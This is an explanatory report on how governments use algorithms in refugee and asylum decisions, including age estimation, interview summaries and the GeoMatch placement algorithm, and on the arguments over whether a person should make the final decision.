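# Human participation in government algorithms that make decisions about refugees

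## Which decisions about refugees involve algorithms

A refugee is someone whom a government or the United Nations refugee agency has recognised as needing protection from persecution. An asylum seeker has applied for that protection and is waiting for an answer. Between arrival and settlement, officials decide who the person is, sometimes how old they are, whether their account justifies protection, and where they will live. For some people, officials later decide on detention or removal. Governments now use or plan to use algorithms in some part of each of these steps. An algorithm is any procedure that a computer follows to turn data into a result, from a simple scoring rule to a large language model. Large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, learn from huge quantities of text and write new text in reply. How much say people keep over the outcome depends on the step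 at which the software is used and what it does there.

### One case, from arrival to settlement

This section uses the example of a seventeen-year-old who reaches northern Europe without papers and asks for asylum. No country uses all the tools below, but each is used at a stage that most asylum systems share.

Officials first establish an applicant's identity. *Gesetzesvorhaben im Bundestag*, an article in the newspaper taz, describes a bill that went before the German federal parliament in October 2026. The bill would let officials compare an applicant's photograph with images on the internet, including social media profiles, when they doubt what the applicant has told them. The monitoring group Statewatch has also described a tool, under development at the EU Asylum Agency, that would help identify nationality from the way a person speaks.

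Another decision is whether a refugee is a child, because children have a right to different housing, care and procedures. In Britain, the Home Office (the interior ministry) published a guide on 29 May 2026 to the software it intends to use for estimating age. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) explains that the software turns a photograph of the face into numbers and returns an estimated age. *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that the Home Office plans to start using it in 2027, although the ministry's own tests found that the technology performed worse on some groups, notably Africans.

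An asylum case usually centres on an interview in which the applicant tells an official, often through an interpreter, what happened and why going back would be dangerous. The transcript becomes a main piece of evidence. Since April 2026, every asylum caseworker in Britain has had a tool that summarises the transcript, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group.

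Refugee status determination is the legal decision on whether a person qualifies for protection. Officials compare the applicant's account with what they know about the country of origin and apply the law. In September 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC revealed that the Dutch immigration service had used two chatbots, Robin and ChatIND, for nine months in handling asylum claims without entering them in the national register of algorithms (reported in Joop's *IND gebruikt in het geniep AI-systemen bij behandeling asielaanvragen*).

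Placement is the decision on which region or town the person will live in. It can come before or after the decision on protection. Germany and Switzerland, for example, spread asylum seekers across their regions while their claims are still open. A placement algorithm is software that scores locations for each family and recommends an assignment. According to *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026), the Dutch reception agency, COA, has been trialling one called GeoMatch since 2025 and expects it to help allocate more than 35,000 refugees a year among 35 labour-market regions.

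Other people arrive through resettlement, in which a government takes in refugees from the country where they first found safety. Their need for protection has already been established, so the first decision involving the government's software may be where they will live.

Enforcement is the last stage and applies only to some people, such as those whose claims fail or who return unlawfully after removal. In November 2025 and February 2026, the Home Office tested cameras at the Welsh port of Holyhead that compare passing faces with a watchlist, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026).

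### Four jobs for an algorithm

Some of these tools prepare evidence for an official to weigh, such as an interview summary or an age estimate, without recommending whether to grant protection.

Other tools rank cases by urgency, risk or some other score, and the order determines which file an official opens next or how closely the official examines it. Britain has such a tool for immigration cases, called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases). Open Rights Group's October 2026 press release, *New report*, lists it alongside software that searches the phones of people who enter irregularly and software that flags suspected sham marriages with a red or green light.

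Third, some algorithms recommend an outcome. GeoMatch recommends the three regions where a refugee seems most likely to find work, and a COA employee then chooses the region, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register entry *Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024).

Finally, an algorithm decides alone when its output takes effect without any person having to act. The Holyhead cameras work this way for nearly everyone who walks past. The records list 10,264 sightings of faces and two positive alerts. An official reviews each alert before anyone acts on it, but the system automatically deletes the data of anyone who doesn't set off an alert, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office publishes LFR privacy assessment for immigration enforcement*. So the software alone decides that an unmatched face is of no interest. Perhaps this attracts little notice because the person loses nothing by it.

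Forster (2022), in *Refugee protection in the artificial intelligence era*, thought that any attempt to rely solely on AI to decide refugee status would be highly controversial. The British and German governments say that people decide whether to refuse someone protection and will continue to do so, and in the Netherlands a person must always make this decision.

Systems also differ in how tightly their output binds the official. Forster borrows a scale for this from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government. A decision is "algorithm-based" if the official merely has the analysis available, "algorithm-driven" if the official must take it into account and so has less discretion, and "algorithm-determined" if the output triggers consequences automatically. A decision made with GeoMatch is algorithm-based as long as the COA employee may choose a region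 other than the software's three. If the rules confined the employee to those three, the decision would be algorithm-driven. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) gives a fuller taxonomy of such arrangements in migration and asylum, meant for judging their effect on fundamental rights.

### When a human makes the final decision

Official accounts of these tools nearly always include an assurance that a person makes the decision. The British minister Alex Norris told Parliament on 28 April 2026 that caseworkers cannot use the summarising tool to decide a claim, because its designers had the "Human in the Loop" principle in mind (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Under this principle, a person must act before an algorithm's output takes effect. The Home Office's privacy assessment for face recognition includes a similar assurance that the technology "does not make enforcement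 decisions".

Such assurances can be true even if an official's own judgement didn't produce the result. The final decision maker is whoever or whatever determines the outcome when nobody intervenes afterwards, so an official who signs a refusal is the final decision maker.

Software that prepares evidence can affect an asylum decision without recommending an outcome. For example, an applicant might mention, three hours into an interview, that the police came to her sister's house asking for her, and the software's summary might leave this out. An official who reads the summary may then find no sign that the police are looking for her in particular and refuse the claim, even if the official reasons well from what the summary contains. The full transcript still exists, but reading it takes the time that the tool is meant to save. Ola al Khatib, who studies government algorithms at Utrecht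 University, told NRC that people trust such tools too much, so the tools' errors can end up in asylum decisions.

Ranking affects how officials distribute their attention. The German bill would have software search closed asylum cases for links between applicants' characteristics, including their names, and the eventual decisions. Officials would see these patterns, which would influence how intensively they examine new claims; taz takes this to mean a superficial check for some applicants and a severe one for others. Alexander Steen, a computer scientist at the University of Greifswald, gives an example in the taz interview *Informatiker über KI in Asylverfahren*. If software finds that people from a certain group have presented forged documents more often than average, the next applicant from that group immediately comes under suspicion, and the official may stop examining the claim objectively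 without noticing. Steen points out that a correlation across a group is not a probability about one person in it. Officials would still decide every case, but the software would influence how much they doubt each applicant.

Algorithmic recommendations carry a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the other evidence. Steen expects officials to increasingly approve recommendations without scrutiny, and says the bias appears even when a system warns of its possible errors or explains its output. Heavy workloads make this bias worse. Alajak and colleagues cite research on American welfare offices in which caseworkers who were short of time deferred to automated risk scores.

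Officials can still use their own judgment in some cases. Someone who distrusts a summary can open the transcript, and the COA employee who looks at GeoMatch's three regions also considers where the refugee has friends or family. Meaningful human involvement, as opposed to a rubber stamp, requires a reviewer with the authority, information, time and competence to change the result. Time may be the hardest of these to secure. As taz observes, if German officials checked by hand all the information the software gave them, the government would lose most of the efficiency it hopes for.

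In *How AI May Reshape Humanitarian Decisions About Refugees*, an opinion piece in Undark, the researcher Mona Hedaya describes how aid agencies in Jordan have for years compared refugee households using a standard framework that involves no AI. The framework covers income, debt, health, housing and the burden of caring for others. Hardship that fits these categories is easier to register and rank than hardship that doesn't, whoever makes the final decision.

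### Who can take part, and when

Both officials and the people a decision concerns can take part while developers design the system, while an official handles the individual case, and after the decision. Discussions of human participation tend to focus on officials.

| Stage | Officials | Refugees and asylum seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Tell developers what information they need and how the output should look | Share in choices about purpose, data and rules (co-design) |
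| Individual case | Check the output, then accept it or depart from it (an override) | Say where they want to live, explain their circumstances, correct mistakes in the file |
| Afterwards | Record reasons for overrides, monitor results, change or stop the system | Find out that software played a part, challenge the decision, report how it turned out |

The Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford University and ETH Zurich developed GeoMatch, a tool that recommends where to place refugees. Stanford University's *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions* gives the lab's own account of its work. The lab asks caseworkers how they use the information they have before it writes any code. In the United States, staff at one agency kept a separate spreadsheet of recent placements to avoid sending too many families to one place at once. When the developers learned of it, they added the figures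 to the tool's screen. Officers may accept, modify or disregard any recommendation, and the lab later studies the pattern of overrides.

In the same account, refugees participate mainly through interviews about how placements affect them and their new neighbours, which give developers useful information after the placement has happened. In the Dutch procedure, a refugee's wishes count during the individual case, but only as something the COA employee considers alongside the software's advice. Preference-based matching would give refugees more influence, since it assigns them using their stated preferences for places.

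### Why refugees are in a weak position to object

Software helps officials make decisions about many people, including taxpayers and benefit claimants. Refugees and asylum seekers have fewer ways than most to challenge those decisions.

Refugees depend on the authority that judges them, so their consent means little. *Recital 60* of the EU AI Act describes people in migration and asylum procedures as often particularly vulnerable and as dependent on the outcome of the authorities' actions. Alajak and colleagues give the example of Dutch officials searching asylum seekers' smartphones, where applicants formally agree but have no alternative. Refugees seeking resettlement also have little choice, because places are scarce. Only 37,000 refugees obtained one in 2025, while the UN refugee agency expects 2.4 million people to need one in 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Las necesidades de reasentamiento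 de refugiados supera ampliamente la oferta de plazas* (2026). A family that dislikes the town an algorithm proposes therefore has little bargaining power.

People can still depend on the government after it recognizes them as refugees. TPI Media Group reported that in February 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security claimed the power to detain refugees who have lived in the country for at least a year without acquiring permanent residence, which could affect about 100,000 people. The policy involves no algorithm, but it gives these refugees a reason to hesitate before complaining about one.

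Some countries let settled foreigners vote in local elections, but an asylum seeker can almost never vote for the government that is deciding the claim. Forster quotes a United Nations expert on racism who found that governments also keep broad, unreviewable powers over borders and immigration, without the constraints that normally protect citizens. In the debate over the German bill, Clara Bünger, who speaks on home affairs for the Left party in the Bundestag, said the government was using refugees as guinea pigs for technology it would not yet dare to apply to German citizens. Bünger opposes the bill, but governments do have an incentive to try new technology first on people with little political power and weaker legal protection.

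Applicants who struggle with the language and don't know the procedure are also unlikely to spot a fault in a summary written in Dutch, let alone ask how the software produced it. Since June 2026, people seeking asylum in the Netherlands have had to fill in their own applications on a tablet. After a hundred days, the Dutch refugee council and the asylum lawyers' association found that applicants sometimes did not understand the questions, and did not know that they could say so or that they could speak openly about trauma or sexual orientation, according to Nieuws.nl's *Veel mis met nieuwe aanpak asielaanvragen, ziet VluchtelingenWerk*. The compulsory preparatory talk with a lawyer takes place only two days before the official interview, as a lawyer explains in Dagblad010's *Zorgen over zorgvuldigheid bij behandeling asielaanvragen door IND* (2026).

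The last difference is the harm a mistake can do. International law forbids refoulement, the return of a person to a country where they face a real danger of persecution, torture or similar abuse. If an error leads to refoulement, a successful appeal may come too late to protect the person. Digital records can also do harm years after an official creates them. In Forced Migration Review's *Digital disruption and displacement* (2024), Natalie Brinham and Ali Johar describe the case of Jafar Alam, a stateless Rohingya refugee from Myanmar. In 2016 India issued Alam with its digital identity card, to which he was then entitled, and it let him open a bank account and enrol in school. The following year the government declared Rohingya refugees illegal. Police arrested Alam and accused him of obtaining the card unlawfully, and he served a year in prison. When he was released, the card was frozen,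 which cut him off from school and any money from relatives abroad.

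## How a placement algorithm chooses a place to live

GeoMatch, which the Dutch reception agency COA is trialling, is the best documented placement algorithm. Its developers have published the method and, in September 2026, the results of a randomised trial in Switzerland. Researchers and journalists have also obtained internal documents about the Dutch version. GeoMatch's recommendations depend on several judgements, made before an official sees them, about what counts as a good result and for whom.

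### From old records to a score for each region

GeoMatch starts with government records of refugees who arrived in earlier years. The Swiss version uses the migration authority's register of asylum seekers and the jobs that employers reported for them (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*). The Dutch version combines COA's files, which go back to 2014, with national statistics office data on who later found work, according to Alajak and colleagues.

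For each region, the software fits a separate model using gradient boosted trees. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone was over 35 on arrival or speaks Arabic, and gives the same estimate to everyone on the same branch. A single small tree predicts badly, so boosting builds a long series of them, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the estimates. Nobody has to specify in advance which combinations of traits matter in each region.

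The Swiss authority let the software use only each person's gender, age, marital status, nationality, native language, family size and date of arrival. Its register contains nothing on education, occupation, past jobs or knowledge of the local language. The Dutch version includes education and work experience.

When a refugee arrives, the software runs that person's details through every regional model, producing 26 estimates in Switzerland, one for each canton (state), and 35 in the Netherlands. Each estimate reflects how people with similar records fared in that region. Alajak and colleagues point out that the Dutch data contain no information on current vacancies. If a large employer opens in a region, the estimates there will not rise until refugees have found work with it and the statistics office has recorded their jobs.

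### One score for a family

Families move together, so the software has to turn the adults' separate estimates into a single score. The Dutch version uses the chance that at least one adult finds work. If two partners have chances p1 and p2, the score is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

If one partner has a 0.30 chance of finding a job and the other has a 0.10 chance, the probability that neither finds one is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. The family's score is therefore 0.37, the probability that at least one of them finds a job. The formula treats the partners' chances as independent, which is doubtful for parents of small children, since one parent's job may keep the other at home.

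The Swiss authority asked for the average instead, which is 0.20 for the same couple. The two rules can send a couple to different places. Suppose that in one region the husband has a chance of 0.40 and the wife 0.02, while in another each has 0.22. The first region scores higher under the Dutch rule, 0.41 to 0.39, and the second scores higher under the Swiss rule, 0.22 to 0.21.

The Dutch formula also gives less weight to the partner who is less likely to find work. If the husband's chance is 0.30, each extra point on the wife's chance adds only 0.7 of a point to the family's score. The Utrecht researchers told the trade publication Gemeente.nu that the algorithm mainly uses the prospects of the family member most likely to find work, usually the man. That is an overstatement, because the formula counts both partners, but it does give a woman's prospects less weight whenever the man's are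 better.

### Dividing a limited number of slots

Each region has a limited number of places. Swiss law divides asylum seekers among the cantons roughly by population, so Zurich gets 17.9% of them and Appenzell Innerrhoden 0.2%, and a further rule spreads several nationalities across the cantons in the same proportions. The software looks for the assignment with the highest total score within these limits. Let s(f, r) be the score of family f in region r, and let x(f, r) equal 1 if the family goes there and 0 if it doesn't. The software maximises the sum of s(f, r) × x(f, r), with each family assigned to one region and no region exceeding its number of places.

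Take two families and two places, A and B, with one slot each.

| | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Family 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Both families would do better in A. If family 1 goes there, the total is 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65. If family 2 goes there, the total is 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85. The software therefore sends family 1 to B, its second-best place. Compared with the first option, family 1 loses 0.10 and family 2 gains 0.30.

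In practice, family 2 may arrive months after family 1 needs a home. The software in the Swiss trial used a "minimum-discord" rule. It simulates the families likely to arrive later and recommends the available canton that least disturbs the slots it expects them to need. Family 1 might therefore go to B because of a family that the software has only projected from past arrivals. *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (Bansak, 2020) found that this rule came close to the best result possible with hindsight, but sent people to the same places in bursts. The paper therefore proposed another version that spreads arrivals over time but slightly lowers expected employment. The Dutch score likewise combines a family's own chances with the effect on later arrivals and how full the region already is.

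This makes a recommendation hard to explain to the family it concerns. In *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (2023), researchers working on GeoMatch attribute most of the difficulty to opportunity cost, the value of a slot to whoever would otherwise get it. For example, nothing in family 1's own file explains why the family was sent to B.

### Choices that no data can settle

Data on how many refugees found work in a region cannot settle whether an algorithm should maximise work rather than health, children's schooling or living near relatives. The Swiss authority chose to measure the share of months in work over the first three years. The Dutch developers chose to measure whether a person has held any job within twelve months of moving into permanent housing. Either choice is defensible, but they would favour different places, since a region with plenty of seasonal work would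 do well on the Dutch measure and perhaps poorly on the Swiss one.

The family rule is a judgement of the same kind, and it affects who gets scarce slots. The Swiss average gives a couple whose chances both rise by five points the same weight as a single person whose chance rises by five, while the Dutch formula gives the couple more.

Maximising the total is also a choice. In the two-family example it happens to help the family with the worse prospects. But suppose that everyone's chances are twice as high in place A as in place B, so that a strong family has a chance of 0.60 in A and 0.30 in B, and a weak family has 0.20 and 0.10. Maximising the total now puts the strong family in A and the weak one in B, for a total of 0.70, and leaves the weak family with a chance of 0.10. A government that cared most about the worst-off family would swap the two and accept a total of 0.50. A prediction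 model can estimate the chances in both examples, but those estimates give no reason to prefer one rule to another.

Switzerland's nationality quotas limit how far the software can place refugees where they know the local language. Refugees placed on the side of the country's German–French language border that matches a language they know are more than twice as likely to be in work over their first five years, according to earlier research that Bansak and colleagues cite. Swiss politicians may have good reasons for the quotas, such as sharing responsibility evenly, but some refugees wait longer for a job as a result.

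### What the backtests promised

The method first appeared in *Science* in 2018, in a study by Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and others. No government had tried it, so they relied on backtests. In a backtest, researchers fit models to older records, then use the software to choose hypothetical placements for a later group of refugees whose actual placements are already known. The models predict how many of these refugees would have found work in the places the software chose.

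The Swiss backtest used records from 1999 to 2013 and reassigned people who had arrived in 2013. It predicted that employment in the third year would rise from 15% to 26%. The American backtest reassigned refugees whom a large resettlement agency had placed in late 2015 and 2016. When the developers recently reran that analysis, the actual employment rate was 33.7% and the predicted rate under the algorithm was 46.9%.

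These predictions have a known weakness called the winner's curse. Every estimate contains some error, so software that picks the highest of dozens of estimates will tend to choose places whose estimates are too high. If the same models are then used to evaluate the placements, these errors count as gains. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) applied the 2018 method to simulated refugee data that resembled the real setting, except that no placement policy could do better than chance. The method still showed gains of around 60%, about as large as those in the published studies. The problem remained even with accurate models, random historical placement and separate data for fitting and evaluation.

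The developers replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzed the 2018 American data with methods that correct the model's predictions using actual outcomes. One method ignores the predictions and uses only refugees whom the agency happened to have sent where the algorithm would have sent them, giving extra weight to those in places the agency rarely used. The estimated gains ranged from about 10 to 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for the original method, so the American gain was probably real. The estimates are imprecise, though, because few refugees happened to be sent to the place the algorithm preferred, and some of the uncertainty ranges include zero gain.

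### The Swiss trial

The Swiss State Secretariat for Migration tested GeoMatch in a randomized trial, which gives stronger evidence than a backtest. Between January 2020 and June 2023, it randomly chose which refugees received a GeoMatch recommendation. For the others, the recommended canton was drawn at random within the same quotas, which is close to how the authority normally places people whom it may send to any canton. The analysis covered 2,000 cases, each an individual or a family placed together. Officers saw the same screen for both groups, and neither they nor the refugees knew where the recommendation came from. Stanford's ethics board waived the requirement for the refugees' consent. Officers followed the recommendation in about 97% of cases.

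Each group had an identical set of slots, so any gain in the GeoMatch group had to come from a better fit between people and places, not from getting more slots in prosperous cantons.

In the comparison group, adults worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or about a tenth, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 4.33 points, which barely excludes zero. The gap was close to zero during the first year and widened later. After three years, at least one adult was working in 47.7% of the comparison cases, and the GeoMatch figure was 5.2 points higher.

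Refugees placed in 2022 and 2023 gained 3.9 points in months worked, while those placed in 2020 and 2021 had no measurable gain. The researchers attribute the difference to the pandemic, because the first models relied on data from before it. In 2020 and 2021, the software's ranking of its top cantons had almost no relation to who found work. The researchers had not planned this comparison by year, but they had warned of the problem in the analysis plan they registered before seeing any results. Their explanation seems right given the timing. It also supports the complaint about historical data, because officers kept receiving recommendations that looked reliable but were of almost no use in predicting employment.

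At three years, the gain for individuals was 4.6 points, less than half of the 11 points in the 2018 backtest. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the backtest ignored the nationality quotas, reassigned a whole year's arrivals at once and used more facts about each person. For the system that the authority actually ran, the models forecast a gain of 3.0 points for the 2022 and 2023 arrivals, a little below the 3.9 points later observed.

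The people who built GeoMatch also ran the trial's evaluation, though they took no payment from the Swiss government. About 84% of the adults were men, and at least 92% of the cases had only one adult, so the trial provides almost no evidence about which family rule works better. Most importantly, the trial compared GeoMatch with something close to a lottery. Dutch staff have interviewed refugees since 2016 and tried to send them where their prospects are good, and GeoMatch may not do better than an attentive caseworker even if it does better than a random draw.

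COA aims to raise employment within the first year by four percentage points, which it describes as an improvement of a third. The Swiss groups hardly differed over that period. *Woo-verzoek GeoMatch* (2025), a freedom-of-information request to COA by the journalist Evaline Schot, describes the Dutch pilot as based on a randomised trial with a control group. COA does not appear to have published any results as of December 2026, so its expected gains are still based on backtests.

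Placement algorithms may no longer be in use in the United States. A 2026 Stanford University account names only the Dutch and Swiss pilots as current and refers to the university's work with an American agency in the past tense. The annual limit on refugee admissions fell from 125,000 in January 2025 to 7,500, according to University at Buffalo's *Lasting employment barriers for Buffalo's refugee communities* (2026). Fewer arrivals also limit what an algorithm can achieve, because the gains from matching grow with the number of people and slots it can combine.

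### The dispute over bias in the Dutch version

Alajak and colleagues studied 35 internal documents and concluded that GeoMatch risks discriminating by ethnicity, gender and marital status. One of their criticisms is that the data count a refugee who works for a single day in the first year as a success, whereas the statistics office's measure of wellbeing requires at least twelve hours a week for six months. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, COA also names taxable income as a target, which would weaken this criticism, but the technical documentation the researchers obtained defines success as having any job.

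The developers also left out people who had moved away from their first region, because they could not tell which region to credit for a later job. About a fifth of refugees in the Netherlands move. Alajak and colleagues argue that leaving them out hides bad matches. It probably does, but some of them will have left to take up a job, so it is hard to tell which regions look better than they should as a result. The Swiss trial largely avoids this problem, because the law restricts moves between cantons and only about 5% of the comparison cases included someone who moved.

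Charts for each region rank GeoMatch's inputs by their influence on its predictions. Age and date of placement ranked highest in nearly every region. Country of origin, language, sex and marital status also ranked high, while experience in particular industries ranked low, even IT experience around the technology hub of Eindhoven. Alajak and colleagues infer from these rankings that GeoMatch does not match people to regions by their skills in any meaningful way.

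That inference is plausible, but the charts alone cannot establish it. They show how much each input helps predict who finds work within one region, while placement depends on differences between regions. If being older lowered a person's chances by the same amount everywhere, age could top every chart without affecting where anyone was placed. Experience in a particular industry may also rank low because few people have it, even if it matters a great deal to them.

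According to a footnote, the developers projected that GeoMatch would be worth EUR 5.3 million a year in saved welfare payments and extra tax revenue. Without sensitive inputs such as religion and ethnicity, the projection fell to EUR 4.5 million. The 15% drop means that those inputs did change where the software would send people, though most of the projected benefit remained without them.

COA states in the register that it uses data on ethnicity and religion only to check for bias, not to develop the algorithm. This is compatible with the footnote if the developers tested both versions and COA adopted the one without those inputs. But the register's list of data still includes country of origin and mother tongue, which both reveal a lot about ethnicity. Gemeente.nu quotes an internal report that made the same point and concluded that the risk of discrimination was high.

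The developers point to audits completed before the Dutch pilot, including an impact assessment. Their director, Michael Hotard, told Stanford University that the team regularly reviews outcomes for key groups and can adjust the algorithm if it finds signs of harm. But Alajak and colleagues report that, in those audits, the consultancy Deloitte found the model "fed more than it needs" and did not review key safeguards, and another consultancy, Berenschot, warned about stand-ins for ethnicity and religion.

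Whether using a person's origin is unfair depends partly on how the software uses it. The software might identify a region where Eritreans do well and earlier arrivals help newcomers find jobs. It might also steer an Eritrean nurse away from a region with a shortage of nurses, because employers there refused to hire other Eritreans. Past records show only high or low employment, not the reasons for it.

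Alajak and colleagues also object that the algorithm gives the best places to those who already have the best chances. The two examples above show that this can happen but does not have to. It happens where good places help strong candidates most, and nobody has published evidence on whether Dutch regions follow that pattern. In the Swiss trial, among cases placed in 2022 and 2023, 34.4% had no work over three years with GeoMatch, compared with 39.0% without it, so the gains did not go only to people who would have found jobs anyway. Under the 2023 proposal for GeoMatch, an agency worried about this can define the groups and a fairness rule. Swapping two families may barely reduce total employment while greatly improving the position of the worse-off group.

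### When matching does worse than the old policy

A placement algorithm that raises employment on average can still lower it for some groups of refugees. In *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes*, Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) call a matching harmful to a pool of refugees if fewer of them find work than would have under the previous policy. The harm is counterfactual because it is defined by comparison with placements that were not made.

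The two-family example shows how this can happen. Suppose the old policy would have sent family 1 to A and family 2 to B, for a total of 0.65. The software swaps them because it expects 0.85. But suppose few people like family 2 have lived in A, and its real chance there is 0.20 rather than 0.45. The swap then yields 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, which is worse than the old policy's total. Lee and colleagues argue that such errors are likely, because a new placement policy sends different kinds of people to each region than the old records describe.

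One proposed way to avoid harmful matchings, which leave fewer refugees employed than the old policy would have, starts with past pools of refugees whose employment results are known. A matching cannot do worse than the old policy if it moves only the people who did not find work under that policy. Researchers calculate the smallest changes to the predictions that would make the software choose such a matching. They then train another model on many past pools to make similar changes for new arrivals, whose results are not yet known. In simulations with synthetic data, this made harmful matchings less likely, but it cannot rule them out. An official who checks recommendations one family at a time has little chance of noticing a harmful matching, because the loss appears only when someone compares the whole pool with what the old policy would have achieved.

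## The arguments over whether an algorithm should have the final say

People shape every algorithm by choosing its goal and data. Huq (2020) concludes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that a right to a human decision adds something only if a person judges the case after the software has assessed the individual. The alternative is to let the software's output stand unless somebody intervenes. Most of the debate concerns refugee status determination, where governments have been most reluctant to automate.

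### Someone has to answer for a refusal

One argument for requiring a person to make the final decision is that a government uses power over people when it refuses them protection. Whoever uses such power should be able to give reasons and face consequences for a bad decision, and software can't face consequences.

The accountability argument for giving a human the final say works only if whoever answers for a decision must also have made it. Ministers already answer for thousands of decisions they never see, and a government could make a named official responsible for everything a system does. Requiring a human signature also doesn't guarantee much human judgment. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025), the US state of Nevada planned software that would draft rulings on unemployment benefits and cut the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee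 who agreed with the draft would sign it, but if the referee revised it, the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy. This makes agreeing much easier than disagreeing, and a referee who signs the draft is answerable for reasons that the software supplied.

Officials can also leave decisions unexplained when they don't use software. According to the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025), nobody in Britain is accountable for the results of the asylum system as a whole. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, Tuckett (2026), reported that 11 of the 102 cases his inspectors examined had gone through a streamlined process, and that many of these had no minutes explaining the decision. The Home Office replied that officials had recorded the reasons elsewhere in the case system.

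Huq adds that automated decisions do have reasons behind them, the ones the designers had when they chose the goal and the data. That is a fair answer when the reason is a general policy, such as giving job prospects priority over family ties, but it doesn't tell an applicant why the government disbelieved her account of an arrest, because no designer considered her account.

### Hearing one person's account

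A refugee claim concerns what would happen to one person, who often holds most of the evidence. A procedure that relies on what happened to similar people ignores that evidence, so an official should listen to the applicant and judge the account individually. In an essay on Britain's use of AI in asylum cases, Roshan Melwani describes software turning a man's halting memories of soldiers into a few neat paragraphs.

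Huq objects that software can use individual evidence too, and that officials also generalise. Both points are true, but some evidence is more closely tied to the individual case. Huq illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past sees that it is. If the screen had been green, the friend's belief would have been different but the owner's would not. An official who knows only that 90% of applicants from a region have won their cases is like the owner, while one who has examined the applicant's arrest warrant is like the friend.

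Huq thinks this distinction matters more when the state assigns blame for past acts than when it makes predictions. An official deciding refugee status has to predict danger, but the prediction often depends on a past event, such as whether the police came to the applicant's sister's house.

Software can predict legal outcomes well without establishing the facts of a case. *The Human in the Feedback Loop* (Kinchin, 2024) describes a study in which researchers trained software on texts from the European Court of Human Rights. It predicted whether the court would find a violation with an average accuracy of 75%. Mentions of the Chechen Republic pointed towards a violation, and mentions of Bosnia and Herzegovina pointed away from one. A country's name can help predict outcomes across thousands of cases, but it can't show whether a particular applicant is telling the truth.

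Kinchin, who teaches law at the University of Wollongong in Australia, also argues that officials and predictive software reason differently. Officials look for the explanation that best fits incomplete evidence (abductive reasoning). An applicant who gives two dates for the same arrest may be lying, traumatised, or converting from another calendar. Predictive software reasons from patterns in earlier cases (inductive reasoning), so it might detect only that people with inconsistent dates tend to lose. This objection applies less well to large language models, which can write out all three explanations, but someone still has to find out which one is true, usually by asking the applicant.

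### Missing facts and old injustices

Officials can learn things that are not in the data. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. People cite cases like this to argue that an official should always be able to overrule the software.

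An official who corrects one mistake may introduce others. In 2005 the US Supreme Court let federal judges depart from sentencing guidelines that had bound them. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate overall. Neither example involves asylum, and a sentencing judge usually has far better records than an asylum official. Still, they show that Taylor's case can't settle the matter alone, because it leaves out the cases in which the human was wrong. Her case does support giving people a way to add or correct facts, whoever makes the decision.

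Software trained on old asylum decisions will also tend to reproduce any prejudice or carelessness in them. Governments rarely correct these records because they seldom learn what happens to people after removal. If someone is killed after being sent home, the file may still show the refusal as correct.

One reply is that officials have the same prejudices, and developers can at least test software for them. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Refugee Status Determination* (Kinchin and Mougouei, 2022) says AI could help address bias but might also repeat its developers' assumptions. Developers can test a placement algorithm against records of which refugees later found work, which is a narrow but real measure of success. They have no such record of which asylum applicants were truly in danger. Kinchin adds that a well-founded fear concerns the future, while training data come from the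 past. After a coup last month, people may be at risk even if earlier applicants like them were not, and an official who reads the news can take that into account.

### Fatal mistakes and human dignity

A wrong refusal can be fatal, and people often infer from this that a human must make the decision. That follows only if human decision makers produce fewer wrong refusals, which needs its own evidence however severe the harm. If adding software made wrong refusals rarer, the same concern would be a reason to use it.

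The gravity of the harm does bear on how much doubt should be enough for a grant. Let p be the probability that an applicant would face persecution if returned, R the harm of a wrong refusal and G the harm of a wrong grant. Refusing has an expected harm of p × R, and granting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × G. Refusal does less harm only if

p < G / (G + R).

If a wrong refusal is nineteen times as bad as a wrong grant, an official who wants to minimize expected harm should refuse only when the chance that refusal is wrong is below 5%. Software might help estimate that chance, but past cases can't show how much worse one error is than the other, so lawmakers and courts have to settle that.

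Software that shows officials how uncertain their conclusions are could help or harm refugee claimants, depending on how the law treats doubt. Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020) argue that officials underestimate this uncertainty and that AI could make it visible. openDemocracy's *Could artificial intelligence improve decision-making in refugee cases* explains that Canadian law requires claimants to prove each assertion, and that a decision maker who is unsure about one rejects it. Under this rule, officials who became more aware of their doubts would refuse more people. If the law resolved doubt in the claimant's favour, the same software could prevent wrongful refusals.

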